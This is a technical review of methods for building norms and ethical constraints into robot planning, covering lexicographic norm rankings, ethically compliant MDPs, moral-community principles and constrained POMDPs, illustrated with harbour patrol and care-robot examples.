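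Gasparini and colleagues therefore solve a sequence of linear programs. In the harbour, the first program would minimise the expected number of steps at rank 15. The next would minimise the expected number at rank 14 without increasing the number at rank 15, and so on down the ranks. After adjusting every agent, the method repeats the process until no agent can improve the result alone.

This can leave the team with a poor plan. Suppose that, after spotting a boat, the drone plans to intercept it and the helicopter plans to monitor it, which is rank 3. Swapping roles would achieve rank 1. But if only the drone changes its plan, nobody intercepts, and if only the helicopter changes, nobody monitors. Either change alone makes the plan worse, so the method may never find the swap.

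A simpler alternative, the magnitude method, replaces ε with a small ordinary number and solves a single linear program. A small enough number always exists, but there is no known way to find it, so the result may not follow the strict order.

The second change, the most-critical-states heuristic, determines which beliefs to plan for. It simulates the team to find states the team might reach, then multiplies the probability of reaching each state by the value of starting from there. It keeps only the states for which this product is bad enough, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and uses the result as the belief to plan for. This focuses planning on situations that could lead to the most severe violations.

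The heuristic estimates the value of a state quickly by assuming that the agents can see everything and coordinate perfectly from then on. It may therefore overlook some dangers, such as an undetected boat, which looks harmless under the assumption that every agent can see it.

### The harbour experiment

Gasparini and colleagues ran each condition 20 times in simulation, with 20 time steps per run. At each step, an agent spotted an unauthorised boat in its area with probability 0.15, or 0.75 if it was monitoring. Intercepting or reporting took two steps and succeeded with probability 0.8. A boat outside the restricted area entered with probability 0.11, and a boat inside left with probability 0.3.

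They compared the magnitude method, using standard heuristics to choose beliefs, with a faster method that used the sequence of linear programs and the most-critical-states heuristic. Values closer to zero are better:

| Agents | Boats | Time, magnitude method (s) | Time, faster method (s) | Value, magnitude method (× 10⁻²⁰) | Value, faster method (× 10⁻²⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 32 | 24 | −5.88 | −5.88 |
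| 3 | 2 | 185 | 80 | −3.68 | −2.61 |
| 3 | 3 | 7,609 | 3,236 | −4.61 | −4.70 |

In the largest case, the new method reduced the average planning time from over two hours to about 54 minutes. But its planning time still grows steeply as agents and boats are added. Adding a third agent multiplied it by about 137 when there were three boats, and adding a third boat multiplied it by about 41 when there were three agents.

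Gasparini and colleagues report no significant difference in policy quality (p = 1.000), which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. With three agents and two boats, the two methods' average values differ by almost 30%, while each method's results varied by less than 2%. However, this difference favours the faster method, and in the largest case its average was only about 2% worse. The faster method therefore seems to lose little policy quality, at least as measured by these values.

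The conference paper sets ε to 1/100,000 when it reports values, but the journal paper does not state its setting. If the journal paper uses the same setting and the 15 ranks above apply, a value of −5.88 × 10⁻²⁰ means that the team spends about 5.9 of the 20 steps at rank 11. At this rank, a boat is in the area, nobody is intercepting or reporting it, and the drone is monitoring unseen. The team would spend almost no time at ranks 12 to 15.

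Gasparini and colleagues also compared their policies with random ones, whose average values ranged from −0.24 to −0.91. The ratio between these values and those of the planned policies is around 10¹⁹, mostly because of the choice of ε. On the same reading, a random team spends up to 0.9 steps at rank 15, four ranks worse than the planned team's usual violation. The comparison shows that the planner is useful, but not how close its policies are to the best possible, or whether they beat a simple rule such as "the drone monitors, and whoever else sees a boat intercepts it". The experiment also does not show that strict ranking improves behaviour, since the magnitude method, which amounts to steep ordinary penalties, did about as well in two of the three cases.

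The faster method saves time partly by stopping early. It works down the ranks until it finds one with an expected value below −0.001, meaning more than a thousandth of a step at that rank, and then ignores all the lesser ranks. Gasparini and colleagues expect this to do little harm, because the graver ranks usually leave few policies to choose from. But if the team cannot avoid rank 11, the method will often stop there. Nothing in the method then directly favors intercepting a boat over reporting it, since either one avoids ranks 11 to 15. This problem could not show up in the reported values, because with ε at 1/100,000, a whole extra step at rank 10 changes the value by only 10⁻²⁵.

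The ranking also applies to each moment separately, so it cannot express a deadline. The conference paper handles such norms with a construction much like the product model. In its version with two agents and three boats, the construction increased the number of states from 781 to 28,360, and building the larger model took 738 seconds before planning began.

### Small risks of grave violations

Over 20 steps with certain outcomes, ordinary penalties would order the histories in the same way as a vanishing ε if each rank's penalty were 21 times the penalty for the rank below. The two differ only when outcomes are uncertain. Under these ordinary penalties, a certain step at one rank is as bad as a 1 in 21 chance of a step at the next rank up, but with a vanishing ε, any chance of the more severe state is worse, however small. The team would then reveal the drone's location in all 20 steps to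 remove a one-in-a-million chance that a boat goes unintercepted for a single step.

Standard utility theory excludes such preferences with an axiom called continuity, which here implies that some small enough chance of missing a boat is no worse than revealing the drone. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Hausner. The theorem shows that dropping continuity and keeping the other axioms leads to values that agents compare in strict order of priority. The team's preferences are therefore consistent, but they may still be unreasonable.

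Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, shows both the appeal and the drawback of such an order. Suppose a doctor must choose between medicines that carry a 20%, a 1% and a tiny risk of death. If death has infinite disvalue, all three are equally bad, because any chance of death makes the expected loss infinite. A strict order of priority correctly selects the safest. But like the ban on any risk of entering an occupied room, it is very demanding. It forbids driving to the pharmacy for a friend's headache, because the drive carries a small risk of death. If a missing apology ranks as worse than an unnecessary one, it also makes the care robot apologise unless it is certain that the room was empty.

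The harbour ranking has a further problem because it ranks whole worlds instead of individual norms. Suppose that revealing the drone would reduce the chance of missing a boat from one in a million to one in a billion. Under this ranking, the team should then keep the drone hidden. Missing the boat with the drone hidden is rank 11, but missing it after revealing the drone is rank 12, because the team breaks secrecy as well as the norms about boats. The planner avoids any chance of rank 12 before it considers rank 11, so it accepts a risk of missing the boat that is a thousand times higher.

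The same thing can happen with large risks. If the patrol boat tries to intercept alone, it fails 20% of the time. If the drone also tries, with the same, independent chance of failure, the chance that both fail is 4%. But the drone then stops monitoring, so a joint failure has a worse rank, and the team should let the patrol boat try alone. This may also explain why the planned teams seem to spend so much time at rank 11 and almost none at the ranks above it.

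Gasparini and colleagues discuss a simpler version of this problem. If two norms are equally severe and unrelated, their model treats breaking both at once as worse than breaking each at a different time. They defend this by saying that they aim to limit the consequences of violations, not to count sanctions, but they acknowledge that a higher rank does not always mean worse consequences. They also consider counting the violations at each level of severity. With this method, the team in the example above would reveal the drone, because it would first compare the risks of missing the boat. They worry that counting might not make breaking a contrary-to-duty obligation worse than breaking the original norm. In the harbour, however, an unreported boat would still be worse than a reported one, because it involves two high-severity violations instead of one.

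Counting violations would still let even a tiny risk of a grave violation override a certain lesser one. Bonet and Pearl's original theory is less extreme because it also allows probabilities to be expressed in powers of ε. An event with probability ε and cost 1 then matters about as much as a certain event with cost ε. Gasparini and colleagues kept ordinary probabilities, so their approach does not balance probability against severity in this way.

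Another remedy is to ignore risks below some threshold. Chad Lee-Stronach proposed this in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), and Smith develops it. The planner's threshold of 0.001 works differently, because it never lets the team increase a small risk of a grave violation to avoid lesser ones. A true tolerance for small risks would allow this, but the result can depend on how one describes the outcomes. Suppose the team ignores risks below one in a million, and a boat could slip through at any of ten places, with a chance of one in two million at each. The team can ignore all ten risks if it counts them separately, but not if it treats "a boat slips through" as one outcome with a chance of five in a million. Smith suggests ignoring risks that are abnormal enough, rather than improbable enough. The harbour team might then ignore the chance that the helicopter's engine fails, but not the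 chance that the drone misses a boat, because a sensor that misses one boat in four is working normally.

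## Ethical theories as limits on which policies are allowed

The only task of Gasparini and colleagues' harbour team was to follow its norms. Most robots also have another task, so designers must decide how that task and the ethics should interact. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) treat task performance as something to maximise and ethics as a limit on how the robot may do the task. They call the result an ethically compliant autonomous system.

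Such a system has three parts. The decision-making model describes the task, for example as an MDP with a map and travel times, and contains no ethics. The ethical context holds the information that a moral judgement needs, such as a list of forbidden states. The moral principle, ρ, is a function that classes each policy as moral or immoral. The system then solves this problem:

maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

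V(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π. Because the principle applies to whole policies, the robot can plan to avoid a violation many steps away. Svegliato and colleagues contrast this with an "ethical governor", a component that checks only the next action, just before the robot takes it.

The price of morality is the value the robot loses by following the moral principle, measured as the largest difference, across all states, between the value of the best policy overall and the value of the best moral policy. *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2020) describes a simulated robot that crosses a library with duties to stay quiet and keep its distance from people. The robot took a longer path, and the price of morality was 12.7, or 15.2%.

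If no policy satisfies the principle, the system is unrealizable, and the developers should reconsider the design. A realizable system may still fail to do its job. For example, a care robot that never leaves its charging point may satisfy every prohibition. Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, treat commitment to the assigned task separately. They compare agents that combine moral constraints with utilitarian reasoning to "dutiful" agents that also preserve their task commitments, and find that the two behave quite differently.

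### Turning a theory into a linear constraint

The method relies on the occupancy measure μ(s, a), which is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Suppose a robot at a door waits with probability 0.5 at each step and otherwise enters, which ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted number of steps at the door is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 1.82. Half of these are waits and half are entries, so each action has an occupancy of about 0.91. Dividing each occupancy by 1.82 recovers the policy's probability of 0.5 for each action.

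The expected total reward is the sum of μ(s, a) R(s, a) over all states and actions. The occupancy measures cannot be negative, and they must balance in every state s′:

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a)

Here d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, so visits to a state equal starts plus discounted arrivals. At the door, 1.82 = 1 + 0.9 × 0.91. Everything in this problem is linear in μ, so standard software can solve it as a linear program. It stays linear if the ethical constraint is also linear, as it is for three frameworks that Svegliato and colleagues propose:

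| Framework | Ethical context | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | Forbidden states F | T(s, a, f) μ(s, a) = 0 for every s, a and f in F |
| Prima facie duties | Duties, penalties for neglecting them, tolerance τ | Σ μ(s, a) T(s, a, s′) φ(s′) ≤ τ |
| Virtue ethics | Behaviour of moral exemplars | μ(s, a) ≤ 1 if an exemplar took action a in state s; otherwise μ(s, a) = 0 |

Under divine command theory, an action is right or wrong because a divine entity commands or forbids it. As a constraint on policies, the theory rules out every action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state.

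Prima facie duties are basic duties that can conflict, such as keeping a promise and preventing harm. In the constraint, φ(s′) is the total penalty for the duties that the agent neglects in state s′. The expected sum of these penalties over the task must stay within the tolerance. The principle's definition does not discount the penalties, but occupancy measures do. With a discount factor of 0.98, a duty neglected 50 steps from now counts about 36% as much as one neglected immediately.

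For virtue ethics, the constraint removes every action that no exemplar took in the same state. It also limits the occupancy of each remaining action to 1, which can be too low. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit would forbid a car from reaching its destination and staying there, because staying can have an occupancy close to 100. Requiring zero occupancy for actions without an exemplar, and dropping the limit on the others, would avoid this.

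### Driving across a city

Svegliato and colleagues tested the frameworks on a simulated car that crosses a city as fast as possible. On each road, the car detects whether pedestrian traffic is light (80% of the time) or heavy, then drives at the speed limit or 10 mph above or below it. The table shows the price of morality on three trips, as a percentage of the value of the unconstrained policy. Since the reward depends on travel time, this percentage is roughly how much longer the trip takes.

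| Framework | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | No speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command theory | Also below the limit in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
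| Virtue ethics | Cautious and proactive exemplars | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The proactive exemplars avoid highways and places full of students, which nearly doubles the cost of the second trip. This result conflicts with the definition of the virtue ethics framework, under which an action is acceptable if any exemplar took it. Adding exemplars can only allow more actions, so it should not raise the cost. The experiment seems to have required the car to be both cautious and proactive.

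Divine command theory and virtue ethics lead to the same loss in performance in two rows of the table because the best behaviour that both permit is to drive at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic.

With a tolerance of 9, the car on the illustrated trip chooses at random between normal and high speed on the first road when traffic is light. Random choices are common when a linear program limits a total, because they let the agent use up its remaining tolerance exactly. A passenger might reasonably ask why a duty of care should depend on chance.

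### The case for keeping ethics out of the reward

Svegliato and colleagues give two arguments against adding ethical penalties to the reward. First, a small change to a reward function can cause a large and unexpected change in behaviour. Second, adding penalties puts the task and the ethics on one scale, which requires a conversion between, say, minutes and danger to pedestrians that developers may not have considered. Svegliato and colleagues raise similar objections to Kasenberg and Scheutz's weighted norms. A separate constraint lets developers change the task without rewriting the ethics, and state the ethics in terms of what the car does and where.

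They tested the practical side of this claim with seven planning and robotics experts who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics. Each expert received a finished model of the driving task and had to impose the same requirements both by changing the reward and by specifying duties, penalties and a tolerance, in random order. The car could never speed in heavy traffic. It could speed in light traffic, or drive at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once in expectation.

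All seven policies based on duties met the requirements and were as fast as the requirements allowed. Most of the policies based on rewards either broke the requirements or drove more slowly than necessary. The experts took an average of 24 minutes with duties and 45 minutes with rewards.

The difference is large, but seven people is a small sample and the assignment suited the duties framework, which takes as input a tolerance on an expected total, such as "at most once in expectation". The fastest permitted policy has exactly one expected violation, which usually requires a random choice. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, so a solver that returns one will usually miss the target whatever reward the expert writes. A requirement such as "never speed" would have been a fairer test.

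The separation is also incomplete, because the duties framework still needs penalties that put different duties on one scale and a tolerance that implicitly sets how much neglect a faster trip can justify. But developers can read the tolerance as a limit on behaviour, which is easier to discuss with a regulator or passenger than the weight of a term in a reward function.

A more basic objection is that the frameworks have little in common with the theories they are named after. The npm page for *morality*, the software library behind the experiments, gives an example in which a programmer sets up "divine command theory" by listing the numbers of three forbidden squares on a grid. Virtue ethics is about character and judgement, but the framework only checks whether an exemplar took the same action in the same state. It can also combine the behaviour of different exemplars. Suppose one nurse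 lifts a resident out of bed, and another uses a patient lift to take a resident out the front door to an ambulance. A robot may copy both actions if its state does not record why the second nurse took the resident outside.

Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge that the frameworks are simplified and encourage others to develop richer ones. They also recommend documenting each system's limits, for example by noting in a car's manual that it accounts for pedestrians but not wildlife. I think the frameworks are best understood as three useful kinds of constraint: a ban, a budget and a list of approved actions.

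### Taking other people's interests into account

None of these constraints depends on how well anyone else fares. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) adds a model of the moral community, the set of agents whose interests count. The model gives each member a set of possible states and a value for each state. Two further functions estimate which state each member is in and how the agent's actions would change it.

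They define three principles, each with a tolerance τ:

- **Act utilitarianism:** the agent may take only actions for which the total expected value for the others is within τ of the highest possible.
- **The Golden Rule:** no action may reduce any member's expected value by more than τ.
- **The veil of ignorance:** the agent's value in a state must be within τ of every other member's value in the matching state, ignoring certain "veiled" facts such as who has right of way.

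The second principle is closer to "do no serious harm" than to "treat others as you would wish to be treated", because it does not depend on what the agent would want. It does protect individuals, whereas the utilitarian principle allows a large loss to one member if the others gain enough.

The test case was a car with right of way where two lanes merge. It could let a car from the other lane in or continue, and every car lost 1 unit of reward for each time step before it merged. The behaviour depended heavily on the tolerance:

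| Principle | No acceptable policy | Always lets others in | Sometimes lets others in | Never lets others in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | – | Below 1.8 | 1.8 to 3.8 | 3.8 and above |
| Golden Rule | – | – | Below 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule, with accident risk | Below 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 and above |
| Veil of ignorance, lane veiled | Below 1.69 | – | – | 1.69 and above |

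The Golden Rule may leave no acceptable policy, which Nashed and colleagues consider a benefit because it alerts developers to a danger. The utilitarian principle always permits at least one action, even if every option is terrible, because it permits whichever has the highest total utility.

They also tested the car with less information about the others. When they replaced its model of how its actions affect other cars with a uniform guess, the utilitarian car never let anyone in, even with a tolerance of zero. Every action then appeared equally good for the others, so the principle allowed whatever was best for the car. When they instead removed its information about the others' states, no policy satisfied the Golden Rule at any tolerance below 60. Missing information can therefore make an ethical constraint either ineffective or impossible to satisfy, depending on how designers write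 it.

Detailed models of other agents also take time to build and to compute with. With about 100 states per agent and four other members, the software produced a policy in under a second, but computing time rises steeply with the number of states. Designers must also decide who belongs to the community. The experiments included only motorists, although Nashed and colleagues mention cyclists, pedestrians and construction workers as reasonable candidates.

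All of these systems follow a principle chosen in advance. If stakeholders disagree, developers can require a policy to satisfy several principles at once, but such a policy may not exist. Kolker and colleagues (2025) plan with several moral theories without requiring a policy to satisfy all of them. They judge decisions by hypothetical retrospection, which means imagining how a decision would look after each possible outcome, given what the agent knew when it acted.

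Suppose a care robot is bringing medicine to a closed room. If it enters and finds someone undressed, a privacy-based theory gives grounds to object that waiting would have avoided this. If it waits and the medicine is late, a welfare-based theory gives grounds to object that entering would have been better. The robot chooses the option least open to such objections. Kolker and colleagues apply this method to sequences of decisions, but their agent still sees the current state and is uncertain only about what will happen and which theory is right.

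### When the agent cannot see the state

Svegliato and colleagues write that a POMDP could replace the MDP, but they evaluate only MDPs. The csauthors.net page on Stuart Russell lists a later conference paper on this extension, *Ethically Compliant Autonomous Systems under Partial Observability* (2024). The analysis below is this report's own and is based only on the 2021 definitions.

The linear program is finite because it has one variable for each combination of state and action. In a POMDP, the agent chooses actions based on beliefs, so the program would need a variable for each combination of belief and action. artint.info's *9.5 Decision Processes* explains that with n states, the beliefs form a continuous space of n − 1 dimensions. Even with only two states, as for the robot at the closed door, the belief can be any number from 0 to 1. A time limit makes the number of reachable beliefs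 finite but often very large. Three actions and two observations give about 60 million possible histories after ten steps.

Keeping one variable per state and action would not work either. The resulting policy would have the robot enter if the room is empty and stay out if it is occupied, but the robot cannot tell which is true. Designers could require the probability of entering to be the same in both states, but that probability is one occupancy measure divided by a sum of occupancy measures, so the program would no longer be linear. A common compromise is a controller with a fixed number of memory states, but *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that finding one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

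Partial observability changes the ban on forbidden states the most. An action is acceptable only if it has zero probability of leading to a forbidden state from any state the agent cannot rule out. The exact probabilities do not matter, so a planner can check the ban by tracking only the set of possible states, a form of belief covered in MIT's lectures on planning (MIT, 2026). This makes the problem finite again, though 16 states give 65,535 possible sets.

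But an error-prone sensor may never rule out any possibility, which is why the care robot could never enter the room under a ban on any risk. In some cases, no policy is acceptable, and the system is unrealizable. Suppose a robot leaves a lift on one of two identical floors and must not block the lift by staying there. A forbidden ward is to the left on one floor and to the right on the other. The robot could comply if it knew which floor it was on, but without that knowledge, no action is acceptable on both floors.

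The virtue ethics constraint has a similar problem. If the exemplary nurse waits outside occupied rooms and enters empty ones, no single action matches the nurse's behaviour in both states. Designers could instead compare the robot's belief with the nurse's, but the nurse may have heard a voice through the door that the robot's sensor cannot detect.

Prima facie duties adapt more easily because a planner can average penalties over a belief just as it averages rewards, which gives a constrained POMDP. However, the tolerance applies to the expected total at the start of the task, so the policy can still take a later action that will probably violate a duty. Suppose the care robot has one room to visit, may look only once, and has a tolerance of 0.05 expected violations. Entering after an "empty" reading uses 0.02 of this. The policy with the highest reward uses the remaining 0.03 by also entering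 one time in six after an "occupied" reading, when the robot believes with a probability of 0.69 that someone is inside.

Partial observability also changes what the price of morality measures. If the robot earns 1 for entering the room and ignores the norm, it always enters and earns 1. If it could see inside and obeyed the ban, it would earn 0.8 on average, since the room is empty 80% of the time. With its real sensor and a ban on any risk of violating the norm, it earns nothing. The price from the starting belief is therefore 1, with 0.2 due to the norm and 0.8 due to the poor sensor.

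Designers can avoid some of these problems by writing the rule in terms of beliefs from the start. In *Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs*, Bramblett and Srivastava (2024) let users express requirements as questions about the agent's belief, with adjustable thresholds, such as "if the probability that the room is occupied is above θ, look again; otherwise enter". They prove that the expected cost of such a policy is piecewise constant, meaning that it changes only when a threshold crosses certain values. For the care robot, one "empty" reading gives a belief of 0.027 and two give 0.0031, so every θ between those numbers leads to the same behaviour if both readings are "empty". A planner can therefore test one value from each interval instead of infinitely many. But if it chooses θ to minimise the cost of the task, it also sets the acceptable risk to the resident, which Svegliato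 and colleagues wanted to keep out of the task's objective.

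## Constrained POMDPs that put a budget on expected violations

A constrained POMDP (CPOMDP) tracks the agent's rewards and costs separately. Designers set a budget for the expected total cost, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within it. Most work on CPOMDPs concerns safety or scarce resources, but designers can use the same algorithms to limit norm violations.

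### How a budget differs from a fixed penalty

The agent solves this problem:

maximise V_R(π) over all policies π, subject to V_C(π) ≤ d

V_R(π) and V_C(π) are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost from the initial belief, and d is the budget. As with rewards, the expected cost of taking action a in belief b is C(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) C(s, a). If there are several kinds of cost, each can have its own budget.

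The Lagrangian form combines the reward and the budget in one expression:

L(π, λ) = V_R(π) − λ(V_C(π) − d)

The agent seeks the policy that maximizes L, while the algorithm searches for the multiplier λ ≥ 0 that minimizes this maximum. For any fixed λ, the problem is an ordinary POMDP with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. A CPOMDP therefore also involves a penalty, but the algorithm derives the size of that penalty from the budget.

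For the care robot with one room to visit and one look, a fixed penalty can produce only three levels of expected violations:

| Penalty per violation | What the robot does | Expected reward before penalties | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.44 | Always enters | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1.44 to 37 | Enters after an "empty" reading | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Above 37 | Never enters | 0 | 0 |

The best policy for a budget of 0.05 falls between the first two rows, with an expected reward of 0.78. Under this policy, the robot also enters after one in six "occupied" readings, chosen at random. The multiplier is 1.44, the value at which entering and staying out are equally good after an "occupied" reading. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) notes that the best CPOMDP policy generally involves such random choices.

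Like the probability limit at the closed door, the budget stays the same when the errand becomes more valuable. If the errand is worth 30 times as much, the multiplier also becomes 30 times as large, and expected violations stay at 0.05.

### Treating a cost as a norm violation

The costs in this literature are usually things like wheel damage, medical tests or visits to dangerous places. Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022), in *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes*, mention one application that is closer to a norm, in which extra costs for certain rooms discourage or prevent a home-care robot from entering them.

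Designers can express a norm as a cost by assigning 1 to every state-action pair that violates it and 0 to all others. This assumes that the current state and action determine whether the robot has complied. For a deadline or a contrary-to-duty obligation, designers must first add a record of earlier events to the state, as in the product model.

Without discounting, the budget then limits the expected number of violations. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) uses a 0-or-1 cost for a single decision, so its budget limits the probability of a violation. Over many steps, the expected number of violations can exceed the probability of at least one. A budget of 0.05 keeps that probability at or below 5%, but it also allows five violations in one run out of every hundred. With discounting, later violations count less toward the budget.

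Designers must also accept that two violations count as exactly twice as bad as one, and that a 50% chance of a violation counts as half as bad as a certain one. Giving each norm its own budget avoids having to compare a breach of privacy with a missed medicine round, but within each budget, violations of equal weight are still interchangeable. Designers must also be willing to tolerate some violations, because a budget of zero again bans any risk of one, which is appropriate for constraints that the agent must never break.

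With cumulative costs, as with restraining bolts, a robot that has walked in on someone still has a reason to leave at once, because each moment it stays adds to the total.

### Linear programs on a grid of beliefs

Since an exact linear program would need infinitely many occupancy measures, Helmeczi and colleagues plan with a finite grid of beliefs.

For the closed door, the grid might contain the beliefs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The algorithm calculates the belief that follows each combination of grid point, action and observation. This belief usually falls between grid points, so the algorithm expresses it as a weighted average of them. For example, a belief of 0.027 has a weight of 73% on 0 and 27% on 0.1. The algorithm treats these weights as probabilities of moving to each point, which turns the problem into an MDP with a finite number of states. A linear program finds the best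 policy for this MDP, with an extra constraint that keeps the expected cost within the budget.

The approximation is optimistic. It treats a robot that believes there is a 2.7% chance the room is occupied as if it had a 73% chance of knowing for certain that the room is empty. The resulting plan can therefore depend on information that the robot will never have.

Helmeczi and colleagues tested the method on six problems with between 2 and 129 states. They used 200 grid points for most problems and 1,000 for the largest, in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. Planning five steps of the rover problem took about ten minutes. With the smallest budget, the linear program predicted a reward of 10.81, but simulations of the policy gave only 6.53, and the policy exceeded the budget by 3%. In an 11-state maze, also with the smallest budget, the policy went over by 17%. In the other four problems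 with a time limit, the policies went over by less than 1%, if at all.

A regular grid of beliefs soon becomes too large. With 16 states and steps of 0.1, it would have more than three million points. Helmeczi and colleagues limit the number by using a coarse grid and adding some points from the next finer one.

Their method can also rule out random choices, which matters for norms that require equal treatment. They note that doctors generally may not choose randomly between treatments for identical patients. Adding yes-or-no variables to the program forces the policy to choose one action for each belief. In most of their problems with a time limit, this barely reduced the reward but greatly increased the computing time.

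### Tree search with an adjustable multiplier

Lee and colleagues avoid planning for every belief in advance. Their algorithm plans while the agent is running and considers only what could follow from its current position. It needs a simulator but not an explicit table of probabilities. Before each action, it repeats four steps:

1. It draws a possible current state from the agent's belief.
2. It simulates a sequence of actions and observations from that state, favouring actions with a high estimated reward minus λ times their estimated cost. A bonus for rarely tried actions ensures that it explores alternatives.
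3. It updates separate estimates of reward and cost for every action along the way.
4. It raises λ if the estimated cost of the best first action is above the budget, and lowers it otherwise.

When time runs out, the algorithm selects an action. If several are almost equally good at the current λ, it chooses among them at random, with probabilities that bring the expected cost as close as possible to the budget.

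Blocking any action with an estimated cost above the budget would be simpler, but Lee and colleagues point out that this can be too cautious, because a few unlucky simulations can push an acceptable action's estimate over the budget.

Their largest rover problem has a 15 × 15 grid and 15 rocks, each of which may be good or bad. That gives about 7.4 million states, compared with 129 in Helmeczi and colleagues' version. They also applied the method to an Atari game. However, the search satisfies the budget only in the limit of many simulations, so an agent that has to act quickly may exceed it.

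Using one multiplier λ for the whole search can also lead to poor plans, because a plan might need a bold first step followed by caution, and no single λ encourages both. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) gives each history its own multiplier. In a problem where the agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger, this reduced the share of runs that exceeded the budget from 59% to 27%, though the average reward also fell, from −4.8 to −16.2. In a navigation problem, the share fell from 10% to 2% with little loss of reward. The change did not help in a carbon-storage problem with a budget of zero, where 8 of 10 runs exceeded the budget with a single multiplier and 9 of 10 with separate ones.

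Robots with continuous movements and sensor readings have too many possible actions and observations for a plain search. In *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning*, Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2023) search over ready-made routines, such as "go to the kitchen" for a care robot, instead of single movements. If every routine stays within its assigned share of the budget, the whole plan stays within the budget, even if the search stops early. The method worked on two robot localisation problems where searches over single movements failed, but someone still has to design routines that stay within their shares.

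### Good histories that pay for bad ones

A CPOMDP limits the average cost over all possible histories, so a policy can behave badly in some if it behaves well in others. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5. Driving over rocks has a cost of 10 in wheel damage, and the budget is 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so the expected cost of tunnel A is 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "not rocky" reading. The average is 5, which just meets the budget. In a simplified version of the problem, always taking tunnel A earns 12, while choosing tunnel B at the start earns 10. The best CPOMDP policy therefore takes tunnel A even after a "rocky" reading, although tunnel B would keep the expected cost within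 the budget. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

This is a particular problem for norms because a better sensor makes more of the violations deliberate. With the care robot's 90% sensor, honest mistakes use 0.02 of the 0.05 budget and deliberate risks use the other 0.03. If the home buys a sensor that is right 99% of the time, honest mistakes use only 0.002, which leaves 0.048 for deliberate risks. The robot then enters after almost one in four "occupied" readings, when it is 96% sure that someone is inside. With a perfect sensor, it would knowingly enter a quarter of the occupied rooms. The expected number of violations is 0.05 in all three cases.

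A limit on the average violation rate can also allow unequal treatment. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* describes how a policy can meet such a limit by never violating it in easy scenarios and often violating it in a hard one. In a care home with ten residents who receive equally many visits, a robot could meet a 5% limit by walking in on one resident half the time and never on the others. The paper's remedy is a separate limit for each scenario, which here would mean one for each resident. This would keep the robot from concentrating its violations on one resident, but at each door it could still walk in often after some sensor readings if it rarely did so after others.

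Stocco and colleagues' results show that average cost can be misleading. In the tiger problem, most of the older method's runs exceeded the budget of 0.9, even though their average cost was 0.66.

The averaging also makes plans inconsistent over time. Before looking, the care robot plans to enter after one in six "occupied" readings. If it gets such a reading and plans again with the same budget of 0.05, its belief that the room is occupied is now 0.69, so it can enter only about 7% of the time. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on when it last planned, even though the rule is the same and the original plan already accounted for this evidence.

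Lee and colleagues keep the plan consistent by resetting the budget to whatever cost the old plan expected from the new belief. After an "occupied" reading, the robot's budget would rise from 0.05 to about 0.115, so the resident behind the door would get less protection just when the robot learns that someone is probably there.

### A limit that applies after every history

Ho and colleagues' remedy is the recursively constrained POMDP, which applies the budget at every point the agent might reach. After any history h, the expected cost of past actions plus the expected cost of the rest of the plan must not exceed the original budget. The agent keeps track of its remaining allowance d(h), which starts at the full budget. After taking action a with belief b, the allowance becomes:

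d(next history) = (d(h) − C(b, a)) ÷ γ

Without discounting, the care robot has an allowance of 0.05 when it looks. After an "empty" reading, entering uses 0.027 and leaves 0.023. After an "occupied" reading, entering would use 0.69, which exceeds the allowance, so the robot must stay out. It cannot enter even with a small probability, because the limit also applies to the history in which it enters. For this reason, a recursively constrained POMDP always has an optimal deterministic policy if any policy meets the limits. The robot's expected reward falls from 0.78 to 0.74, and its expected violations from 0.05 to 0.02.

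The allowance also limits risks that are acceptable separately but not together. If the robot has entered one room after a single "empty" reading, its remaining 0.023 is not enough to do the same at a second room. It must look again before entering, and a second "empty" reading lowers the risk to 0.003, which is within the remaining allowance. Designers still have to decide how often to renew the allowance. With one allowance per day, a robot that has used it up by noon cannot enter any more rooms that might be occupied that day, however small the risk.

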